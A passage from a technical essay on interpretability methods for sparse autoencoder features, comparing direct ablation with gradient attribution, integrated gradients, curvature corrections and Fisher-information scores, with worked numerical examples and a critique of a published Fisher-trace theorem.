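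This is fairly reassuring about interactions among strongly active features, but it doesn't validate single ablation, because an additive effect fitted to random subsets differs from the effect of removing one feature alone. For the redundant pair in the table, the fit would give each feature an effect of 1.5 instead of 0, since the other feature is absent half the time. Random subsets can therefore reveal features that single ablation misses, although the additive fit would leave a third of the variance unexplained in this example.

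Additivity was a much worse approximation for steering. With 16 published steering features and a benchmark of difficult exam questions, the additive model of Ma and colleagues left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%.

Removing more features at once can also reverse the sign of an effect. In the Italian example of Guo and colleagues, removing the feature alone raised the probability of the right answer, but removing it along with nine others lowered that probability to 0.593. Even for a single feature, the effects of removing parts of its contribution need not add up to the effect of removing all of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits each feature's contribution into a part along one dominant direction of the hidden states and a part perpendicular to it. For the 50 features of Pythia-70M with the largest ablation effects,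 removing the whole contributions one feature at a time raised the loss by a total of 1.86, while removing only the perpendicular parts raised it by 1.96.

### The cost of direct measurement

Measuring causal effects takes one edited forward pass for each feature on each input, plus one unedited pass per input. With 65,000 features and 1,000 prompts, that is 65 million edited passes, although each can start at the autoencoder's layer.

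Zero-ablation only needs to be run on active features, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. If 160 features are active at the token of interest, this takes 160 forward passes per prompt, or 160,000 for 1,000 prompts. Ablating features at every position of a long prompt takes more passes, since many more features are active somewhere in the text. Steering can't skip inactive features, because adding a feature's direction can change the output whether or not the feature is active.

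Testing for redundancy takes more computation. Those 160 active features form 12,720 pairs, and even 16 features have 65,536 possible subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 subsets per prompt. Guo and colleagues limited the number of ablations by first selecting features with a statistical method, but their comparison for Gemma-2-9B still covers 29,180 combinations of prompt and feature.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large parts of the model and moving to smaller ones, using gradient approximations to speed up the search in large models. Confirming a finished selection of features takes less compute than the search, because removing twenty features together requires only one extra forward pass per input.

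## Gradient estimates of a feature's causal effect

A gradient can estimate the effect of removing each feature without a separate run for each. Let $g = \nabla m$ be the gradient of an output measure $m$ at one token's hidden state. Putting the zero-ablation edit, $-z_j d_j$, into the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(h - z_j d_j) - m(h) \approx -z_j\,(d_j \cdot g).$$

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution. If the feature's activation is 4 and $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit step along the feature's direction, the attribution is −2. Other interventions use the same slope with a different multiplier, so the estimate is $(z'_j - z_j)(d_j \cdot g)$ for patching and $\alpha\,(d_j \cdot g)$ for steering.

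One estimates the effect of ablating a feature throughout a prompt by adding its attributions over the tokens, each computed with the gradient at that token. These gradients include effects that reach later tokens through attention. A feature that fires only on "Turkey" can therefore have a large attribution for the word the model predicts at the end of the sentence.

One backward pass gives $g$ at every token, and all the features at a token share it because they affect $m$ through the same hidden state. A different output, such as the log-probability of another word, has a different gradient and requires its own backward pass. The encoder affects only the size of the edit. As Guo and colleagues point out, even an encoder that jumps at its threshold doesn't change the gradient of the later layers.

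Marks and colleagues insert the autoencoder into the model's computation and use standard software to compute the derivatives. They set the software to treat the error term $\varepsilon$ as a constant. Otherwise, it would treat $\varepsilon$ as $h - \hat h$, so any increase in the reconstruction $\hat h$ would produce an equal decrease in $\varepsilon$, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

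### From attention heads to features

Nanda proposed this kind of estimate in *Attribution Patching* (2023) as a fast substitute for patching attention heads and neurons. The method runs the model on two similar prompts, takes the gradient on one, and multiplies it by the difference between the two prompts' activations. In Nanda's example, the prompts differ in whether John or Mary gives away a bag, which changes the name that should come next.

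For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which use about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces of the model's state, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. A single feature usually contributes a small part of the residual stream, so the estimate is more likely to be accurate for it.

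*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applied the estimate to the connections between components and deleted the lowest-scoring connections. Marks and colleagues then applied it to sparse autoencoder features and error terms, and compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts that test grammatical agreement. Most estimates were close, but those for the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and for the early residual stream were too small. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also ranks features by gradient times activation.

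### Saturation

The estimate can be badly wrong for a large change if the output's response has levelled off. Suppose the output is $\tanh(z)$, where $z$ is the feature's activation. This function rises steeply from 0 and flattens near 1. If $z = 3$, removing the feature lowers the output by $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$. The slope at 3 is only $1 - \tanh^2(3) \approx 0.0099$, so gradient times activation gives about 0.03.

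| Activation | Drop in output after ablation | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.030 |

The estimate is fairly good at an activation of 0.5. Above about 0.8, it shrinks as the activation grows, even though the real effect keeps growing, so ranking the cases in the table by attribution would put the most important one last.

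Gradients can also overestimate a feature's effect. If the output is $\max(0, z - 2)$ and the activation $z$ is 3, the slope is 1, so the estimated drop from setting $z$ to zero is 3. The real drop is 1, because the output stops falling once $z$ reaches 2.

The estimated effect of removing several features at the same layer is always the sum of their attributions, but their real effects may not add up this way. For the redundant pair with activations of 1 and an output of $3\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$, both attributions are zero. This is correct for removing either feature alone, but removing both lowers the output by 3, and the attributions still sum to zero.

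### Averaging the slope along the path

Integrated gradients address saturation by measuring the slope at several points between the ablated state and the original one. For a single feature, the average slope gives the exact effect:

$$m(h) - m(h - z_j d_j) = z_j \int_0^1 d_j \cdot g\big(h - (1-\alpha)\,z_j d_j\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The feature is absent at $\alpha = 0$ and has its original activation at $\alpha = 1$. The identity follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the only error comes from approximating the integral with a sum over a finite number of points.

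In the $\tanh$ example, the slope is 1 when the feature is absent and 0.0099 at the original activation. Averaging the slope at the midpoints of ten equal intervals and multiplying by 3 gives 0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. Marks and colleagues instead use ten equally spaced points that include the ablated end of the path and leave out the original end. Here those points would give 1.14, because they include the steepest part of the curve and miss the flattest. That is still far better than the 0.03 given by the slope at the original activation alone, and in their experiments the method significantly improved the estimates for the early layers.

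Following a separate path for each feature would make little practical sense. It takes ten forward and ten backward passes per feature, whereas directly ablating the feature takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. To save computation, features at the same layer have to share the passes, which means moving them all along the path together. (Features at different layers can't share in this way if one depends on the other, so the cost also grows with the depth of the part of the network under study.)

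Moving features together changes what the method estimates. For the redundant pair above, the slope is 3 for the first half of the joint path and 0 for the second half. Each feature gets an estimated effect of −1.5, which add up to the correct joint effect of −3. These estimates are useful for finding redundant features, but they differ from the effect of removing either feature alone.

### Attention and cancelling effects

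*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attribution patching misses some important components because of saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, a small change in a query or key hardly moves that weight, but a larger change might.

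The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key changes, and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction doesn't transfer directly to features of the residual stream, because each feature affects the queries and keys of many later heads. One would need to recompute those heads' attention weights separately for every feature.

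AtP\* also deals with effects that cancel. Suppose that a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1 instead of −0.9, the attribution is zero. AtP\* runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results, so the score no longer has a sign. In this example, blocking the later layer leaves only the direct effect of 1, so the average is not zero.

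The evidence that cancellation is the cause is mixed. Kramár and colleagues highlight three serious misses that this procedure corrected. In two, the direct effect was more than five times the total effect, which fits the explanation, but in the third, the component had no direct effect.

### Correcting for curvature

One can also add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$m(h + v) - m(h) \approx g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\mathsf T} H v.$$

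Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, which describes how the slopes change as the hidden state moves. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compute $Hv$ by differentiating $g \cdot v$, without building the whole matrix. They find that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the layers after the edited component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was a poor guide because the curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it.

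A single second-order correction only helps if the curve is reasonably close to a parabola over the whole edit. When the input to $\tanh$ is cut from 3 to 0, the correction raises the estimated drop from 0.03 to 0.12, still far below the true drop of 0.995. Splitting the edit into five steps and recomputing the first- and second-order terms at each step gives 0.977.

Zhang and Wang's experiments show a similar problem in real models. One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They express the average error for the five attention heads with the largest effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, a single correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and five steps reduced it to 3.0%. In Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to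 18.0%.

On factual questions with Pythia-410M, five steps only reduced the error from 68.7% to 64.4%, and integrated gradients with ten steps still had an error of 63.9%. This is odd because Zhang and Wang changed one attention head at a time, and in that case integrated gradients approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either ten steps were far too few, or something other than curvature accounts for much of the error.

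Zhang and Wang also use the correction as a warning sign. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate completely. The ratio for $\tanh$ at 3 is about 3. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. Where the output is completely flat, as with the redundant pair, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and the correction adds nothing.

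For sparse autoencoder features, the first-order estimate may already be good enough. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. The curvature correction cut the average error by 81% and 86%, but the uncorrected estimates already had correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 with the exact effects, so the correction can hardly change which features rank highest. However, these edits swapped activations between similar prompts, and zero-ablation can make larger changes. Guo and colleagues tested zero-ablation of single features in four combinations of model and autoencoder, and the gradient predicted the sign of nonzero effects in 91–97% of cases.

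Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They therefore measure a small sample exactly and add the median error to all the estimates they didn't check. They use the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. On neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

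The benefit for ranking is smaller, because adding the same number to all the unchecked estimates doesn't change their order by signed effect. Zhang and colleagues found that both approaches identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly. They have not tested the method on sparse features, where the correction would have to skip inactive features.

### Estimating the change in the whole output distribution

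All of these estimates are of a feature's effect on a single number $m$. The KL divergence from the original output doesn't work as $m$, because it is zero before the edit and positive for any change in the output. It is therefore at its minimum before the edit, so its gradient is zero and every feature would get an attribution of zero. For a small edit, the leading term of the KL divergence is quadratic in the size of the edit.

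To derive it, let $g_y = \nabla \log p(y \mid h)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $y$, and let $H_y$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the same log-probability. The output Fisher matrix is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\left[g_y\, g_y^{\mathsf T}\right],$$

where the average is over next tokens, or labels, drawn from the model's own predictions. This is the Fisher information with the hidden state as the parameter and the next token as the observation. For a small edit $v$,

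$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_h \,\Vert\, p_{h+v}) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p(y \mid h) - \log p(y \mid h+v)\big] \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_y[g_y] \cdot v - \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\mathsf T}\, \mathbb{E}_y[H_y]\, v.$$

The probabilities add up to 1 for every $h$, so their sum has a gradient of zero. Written out, that gradient is $\sum_y p(y \mid h)\, g_y = \mathbb{E}_y[g_y]$, and the first term therefore vanishes. Differentiating the same equation again gives $\mathbb{E}_y[H_y] = -G$. The result is

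$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_h \,\Vert\, p_{h+v}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\mathsf T} G\, v.$$

For zero-ablation, $v = -z_j d_j$, and the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, z_j^2\, d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_y\left[\big(z_j\, d_j \cdot g_y\big)^2\right].$$

The expression inside the square is the size of the feature's attribution for the log-probability of label $y$. So the KL divergence from a small ablation is half the average squared attribution over labels drawn from the model's output distribution. The *signed* attributions average to zero for every feature, however important, because $\mathbb{E}_y[g_y] = 0$.

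Suppose that a model gives "s" a probability of 0.9 and some other token 0.1, and that a feature with an activation of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the logit of "s". Removing it has an attribution of −0.05 for the log-probability of "s" and +0.45 for that of the other token. Weighted by the two probabilities, these average to zero. Their squares average to 0.0225, so the estimated KL divergence is 0.0113. The exact value is 0.0129. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the activation:

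| Activation | Estimated KL divergence | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 |
| 0.5 | 0.0113 | 0.0129 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.294 |

The quantity $d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j$ measures the output's sensitivity to the feature's direction and equals the variance of the logits' slopes along that direction, with each token weighted by its probability. The sensitivity is zero for a direction that raises every logit equally, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Unlike the curvature term $v^{\mathsf T} H v$ for a single output, $v^{\mathsf T} G\, v$ is never negative.

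Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Picozzi made edits a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each network. Picozzi computed $\tfrac{1}{2} v^{\mathsf T} G\, v$ before each edit and fitted no scaling factor afterwards. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

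This is strong evidence that the formula works for small edits, which Picozzi deliberately chose. But the size of a zero-ablation depends on the feature's activation. In the two-token example, an activation of 2 already makes the estimate 39% too low. Saturation also affects the quadratic formula, because all the slopes in that formula are measured at the original hidden state.

Estimating the average squared attribution requires drawing labels, and rare labels can dominate the result. In the two-token example, the less likely token accounts for 90% of the average square. A sample of ten labels misses this token about 35% of the time, and the estimate is then one-ninth of the true value. Averaging over thousands of tokens of text largely removes this problem, even with one label per prediction.

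One backward pass can handle all the predictions in a prompt. To do this, one draws a label independently at each position from the model's predicted distribution, differentiates the sum of the labels' log-probabilities, and squares each feature's total attribution. In that square, the products of attributions from different positions average to zero, so half the square estimates the sum of the KL divergences over all the predictions. Using the actual next tokens from the text as labels wouldn't guarantee this, because their gradients need not average to zero.

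### Comparing the costs

Suppose 160 features are active at one token. The compute figures below are in forward passes, counting each backward pass as two, which is Nanda's rule of thumb.

| Method | Passes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for one output | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps, all features together | 11 forward, 10 backward | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps, one feature at a time | 10 forward and 10 backward per feature | 4,800 |
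| One curvature correction per feature | 1 forward, 1 backward, then 1 backward per feature | at least 323 |
| KL estimate with one sampled label | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Direct zero-ablation | 1 forward, then 1 per feature | 161 |

Direct ablation takes less compute and is more accurate than the two methods that correct one feature at a time. A correction is therefore worthwhile only if many features can share its passes.

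Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes all the curvature corrections from one shared product. On Pythia-410M it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. However, the shared product also includes interactions between the features. If the output is $z_1 z_2$ and both activations are 1, removing the first feature lowers the output by 1, which plain attribution estimates exactly. The shared correction changes the estimate from −1 to −0.5. Zhang and colleagues describe giving each component's edit a random sign and averaging over repeated draws, which cancels the interactions on average but makes the estimates noisy.

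Nanda recommends using attribution to find candidate features and then checking them with direct interventions. Checking the top 50 takes 50 forward passes per prompt. This removes features whose effects the gradient overestimated, but it can't recover those the gradient missed. To look for these, Kramár and colleagues intervene on random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

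## The Fisher information of a feature's decoder weights

Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring activations partly with a theorem about the Fisher information of the decoder weights. The current theorem is correct, but it concerns how the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state, not the language model's output. A similar result for the output needs a further assumption, which may well fail for sparse features.

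### Why Fisher information became a measure of importance

Using curvature to decide which weights of a network matter goes back to around 1990. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits by setting some of its weights to zero. They estimated the resulting rise in training error for a weight $\theta_k$ as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, H_{kk}\, \theta_k^2,$$

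where $H_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The estimate assumes that training has converged (so the slope is zero), that the error is nearly quadratic, and that the effects of separate deletions add up. Deleting weights in this order raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and the predicted rise was accurate for about the first 800 of 2,578 parameters. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions between weights, and reported that both of the simpler methods often remove the wrong ones.

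Fisher information can substitute for second derivatives, which are awkward to compute. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses it in elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on a new task without losing an old one. The method penalises each weight's squared change in proportion to $\mathcal{I}_k$, the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix for the old task. The paper gives three reasons for using this matrix: it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it needs only first derivatives, and it never assigns negative curvature.

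Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, apply the idea to unlearning in image classifiers. They compute $\mathcal{I}_k$ on the forget set and on the whole training set, and select the weights whose forget-set value exceeds a chosen multiple of their training-set value. They shrink the selected weights more when the ratio of the forget-set value to the training-set value is larger. The importance ratio makes the same kind of comparison for features.

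Both pruning and elastic weight consolidation multiply the curvature by the squared size of the change. Fisher information alone describes a change of a standard size. Selective synaptic dampening can ignore the size when it selects weights because it compares each weight's Fisher information on two datasets, so a factor of $\theta_k^2$ would cancel.

(The method did poorly when Muhamed and colleagues adapted it to a language model. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions stayed at 98.9% of the original. This is only weak evidence about Fisher scores for features, since the method changes the language model's weights instead of its activations.)

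### The trace under a reconstruction likelihood

The theorem takes the entries of $d_j$ as the parameters and the hidden state $h$ as the observation. It holds the encoder fixed, so the activations are known numbers, and assumes that $h$ has a Gaussian distribution around the reconstruction:

$$h \mid z \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat h,\; \sigma^2 I_D), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b.$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in $h$ and $I_D$ is the identity matrix. In other words, the error $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every entry, whatever the activations are.

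The log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(h \mid z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The direction $d_j$ affects $\hat h$ only through the term $z_j d_j$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{d_j} \log p(h \mid z) = \frac{z_j}{\sigma^2}\,(h - \hat h) = \frac{z_j}{\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

The Fisher matrix is the average of this gradient times its own transpose. Under the assumed likelihood, $\varepsilon \varepsilon^{\mathsf T}$ averages to $\sigma^2 I_D$ for any given activations, so

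$$\mathcal{I}(d_j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2\, \varepsilon \varepsilon^{\mathsf T}]}{\sigma^4} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}{\sigma^2}\, I_D.$$

The identity matrix has $D$ ones on its diagonal, which gives the decoder Fisher trace:

$$\operatorname{tr} \mathcal{I}(d_j) = \frac{D}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}[z_j^2].$$

The same result follows from the one-dimensional Gaussian, whose mean has a Fisher information of $1/\sigma^2$. Changing one entry of $d_j$ by $\delta$ changes the mean of the matching entry of $h$ by $z_j \delta$, so the Fisher information of that entry of $d_j$ is $z_j^2/\sigma^2$. Summing over the $D$ entries gives $D z_j^2/\sigma^2$.

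With $D = 512$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the trace is 1,024 times the squared-activation score for every feature, so both give the same ranking. The theorem gives a new interpretation of the score but can't improve the ranking.

A feature that fires often and strongly has a large Fisher information because many tokens give a clear measurement of its direction. If everything else were known, 10,000 independent tokens with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2] = 2$ would determine each entry of $d_j$ with a standard error of about 0.005. This accuracy depends on the feature's activations and the assumed noise, so the Fisher information can have the same trace for a direction that the later layers don't use as for one that determines the next token.

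Two of the theorem's assumptions can be changed without making the factor $D/\sigma^2$ differ between features, although the proof by Muhamed and colleagues does not include these extensions. If the noise is correlated or its variance differs between entries, with a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the factor becomes $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$. The theorem also lets the decoder weights vary freely, whereas the usual convention fixes each direction's length at one. A vector of fixed length can only move perpendicular to itself, so under the original noise assumption $D$ becomes $D - 1$ for every feature.

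It matters more that the noise variance does not depend on the activations. The assumption is also somewhat artificial because the encoder computes $z$ from $h$, so adding Gaussian noise to $\hat h$ and encoding the result would usually give different activations.

### The theorem's revision and the empirical Fisher

The April 2025 version of the theorem did not rely on this likelihood. It started from the reconstruction loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2$, whose gradient with respect to $d_j$ is $-z_j \varepsilon$. The squared length of the gradient, averaged over the data, is

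$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2\, \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2\big].$$

Muhamed and colleagues then argued that if the squared reconstruction error $\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$ is nearly always below some small bound $\tau^2$, this average is approximately $\tau^2\, \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$. They took this average to be the trace of the Fisher matrix.

The approximation doesn't follow, because a bound on $\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$ only limits the average from above. The current proof includes the caveat that "small reconstruction error alone does not imply proportionality" and uses the Gaussian likelihood instead. Under this likelihood, the result holds exactly for any $\sigma$, including one that describes a very inaccurate autoencoder, so the proof no longer requires small error.

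The earlier argument can fail for the rare and common features in the table of activation-based scores, which have mean squares of 6.4 and 2.0. The rare feature fires on only one of the ten tokens, and the common feature does not fire on that token. Suppose that $\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$ is 0.2 on the token where the rare feature fires and 1 on the other nine. The average squared gradient is then 1.28 for the rare feature and 2.0 for the common one, so their ranking reverses even though the error never exceeds 1.

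In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2 \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(z_j^2, \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2\big).$$

If the covariance is zero for every feature, the squared gradients rank the features by squared activation. But the covariance can be nonzero simply because hidden states vary in length from token to token. For example, an autoencoder whose squared error is always 10% of the squared length makes larger errors on longer hidden states. A feature that fires most strongly when $h$ is long would then have a positive covariance, and the squared gradients would overstate its Fisher information relative to other features.

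The mistake in the earlier version is an instance of a common confusion between the Fisher information and what machine-learning researchers call the *empirical Fisher*. The Fisher information averages over observations drawn from the probability model, whereas the empirical Fisher uses the squared gradients of a training loss on the observations in the dataset. (Some statisticians use the name "empirical Fisher" for a matrix that takes its inputs from the dataset but draws its outputs from the model, which machine-learning researchers simply call the Fisher.) According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the Fisher as a measure of curvature.

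*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows how the empirical Fisher differs from the true Fisher information in least-squares regression. The empirical Fisher weights each example by the square of its residual, the gap between prediction and data. As the fit improves, the residuals shrink and the empirical Fisher approaches zero, although the true Fisher information does not.

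Neither paper applies this to the decoder. For the decoder, the squared gradient norm of the Gaussian log-likelihood averages $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2]/\sigma^4$, while the trace of the true Fisher information is $D\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]/\sigma^2$. Halving every error while keeping $\sigma$ and the activations fixed divides the first quantity by four and leaves the second unchanged, so small reconstruction error can make the two differ more. They agree if $z_j^2$ and $\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$ are uncorrelated and $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error per entry.

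Kunstner and colleagues also warn that the two matrices can differ even when a model fits well. For them to agree, the model must be able to represent the true distribution of the data, and there must be enough data for the model's size. In one of their logistic regression examples, the model's assumptions hold and the empirical Fisher is a good approximation, even though classification accuracy is only 73%. In examples that violate the assumptions, accuracy is at least 85% but the approximation is poor. By the same reasoning, an autoencoder that reconstructs 99% of the variance could still have errors that depend on which features are active.

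The revision doesn't affect the unlearning experiments, because the method of Muhamed and colleagues averages $z_j^2$ and never computes these gradients. It matters to anyone who treats squared decoder gradients from an autoencoder's training code as Fisher information, because they can rank features differently.

### The trace under the language model's output likelihood

To bring in the language model's output, one can keep $d_j$ as the parameter and take the next token $y$ as the observation. This derivation is not in the proof by Muhamed and colleagues. Consider the hidden state at one token position, written as $h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$, and hold the activations and the error term fixed. Moving $d_j$ by a small vector $\delta$ then moves $h$ by $z_j \delta$. If $g_y$ is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid h)$ with respect to the hidden state, the chain rule gives

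$$\nabla_{d_j} \log p(y \mid h) = z_j\, g_y.$$

The next step is to multiply this gradient by its own transpose and average over tokens from the model's predicted distribution. The average of $g_y g_y^{\mathsf T}$ is the output Fisher matrix $G$, so

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{out}}(d_j) = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2\, G], \qquad \operatorname{tr} \mathcal{I}_{\text{out}}(d_j) = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \operatorname{tr} G].$$

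The outer average is over the hidden states in the dataset. The factor $\operatorname{tr} G$ is the output's total sensitivity to changes in $h$, summed over all $D$ dimensions. It differs from one hidden state to another, so it can't simply come out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \operatorname{tr} G] = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr} G] + \operatorname{Cov}(z_j^2, \operatorname{tr} G).$$

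The average sensitivity $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr} G]$ is the same for every feature. The output trace equals this average times the squared-activation score only if $\operatorname{tr} G$ is uncorrelated with $z_j^2$.

A feature's output trace depends partly on how predictable the next token is in the contexts where the feature fires. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and let $s$ be the gradient of the difference between their logits. The output trace is then $\operatorname{tr} G = p(1-p)\lVert s \rVert^2$. One feature fires only where the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, as it might give "s" after the apostrophe in "let's". Another fires only where the two tokens are equally likely. If the two features have the same squared-activation score and the same length of $s$, the output trace is about 25 times as large for the second feature,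 because $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 rather than 0.0099.

Researchers who approximate the Fisher matrix of a whole network make a similar assumption. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced a method called K-FAC to speed up training. For a layer with inputs $a$ and a gradient $g$ at its outputs, the exact Fisher matrix is the average of $a a^{\mathsf T} \otimes g g^{\mathsf T}$. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

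$$\mathbb{E}\big[a a^{\mathsf T} \otimes g g^{\mathsf T}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[a a^{\mathsf T}\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[g g^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

This would be exact if the inputs were independent of the gradients. An autoencoder's decoder is a layer of this kind, with the activations $z$ as its inputs. Applying K-FAC to it gives $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[G]$ for the Fisher matrix of $d_j$, with trace $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr} G]$. So the squared-activation score is, up to a constant, the K-FAC approximation to the output trace. (This application to sparse autoencoders is not from Martens and Grosse.)

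They call the approximation a major one that "likely won't become exact under any realistic set of assumptions". But they found it fairly accurate in practice, and it reproduced the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix for a small digit classifier. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same approximation to estimate how training examples affect a language model.

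Because of this assumption, K-FAC can't represent inputs that produce strong activations and large gradients together, or weights that rarely receive either. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) compared K-FAC with a corrected version that keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. The difference between K-FAC's curvature values and the corrected or more exact ones accounted for most of the error in estimating the influence of training examples. The paper tested networks that classify 64-pixel images of digits, so the size of the error may not carry over to language models.

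I expect the assumption to be worse for ranking sparse features than for training a network. An optimiser can make progress with a rough estimate of the curvature, but an accurate ranking requires the right value for each feature. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens does so in a narrow set of contexts, where $\operatorname{tr} G$ can be far from its average over all tokens.

The independence assumption is also avoidable, and making it saves only a backward pass. Running that pass from a sampled next token, as in the KL estimate, gives $g_y$. Multiplying $\lVert g_y \rVert^2$ by each $z_j^2$ and averaging over many hidden states estimates the output trace for every feature. Kunstner and colleagues note that, in general, a single sampled label gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher.

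Here too, the result depends on whether the next tokens are sampled from the model or taken from the text. In the two-token example with $p = 0.9$, the true value is $0.09\,\lVert s \rVert^2$. If the likelier token always comes next in the text, using the actual tokens gives $0.01\,\lVert s \rVert^2$. If the model is overconfident and the likelier token comes next only 60% of the time, the estimate is $0.33\,\lVert s \rVert^2$. The empirical Fisher can therefore be too small when the model is underconfident on the text and too large when it is overconfident.

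The formula $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 \operatorname{tr} G]$ also covers only one token position at a time. The autoencoder uses the same $d_j$ at every position, so changing it moves the hidden state wherever the feature fires. The gradient for one later prediction is $\sum_t z_{j,t}\, g_{y,t}$, where $g_{y,t}$ is the gradient at position $t$. The squared length of this sum includes products of terms from different positions. If a feature fires equally at ten positions with identical gradients, the full trace is ten times the sum of the ten separate traces. If the gradients point in different directions, they can partly cancel.

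### Why the decoder direction drops out

Neither trace depends on $d_j$ once the activations and hidden states are given, because a trace sums the sensitivity to moving the decoder vector along every axis, regardless of where the vector currently points. Swapping the decoder directions of two features, and adjusting the error term to keep $h$ the same, would not change either feature's traces.

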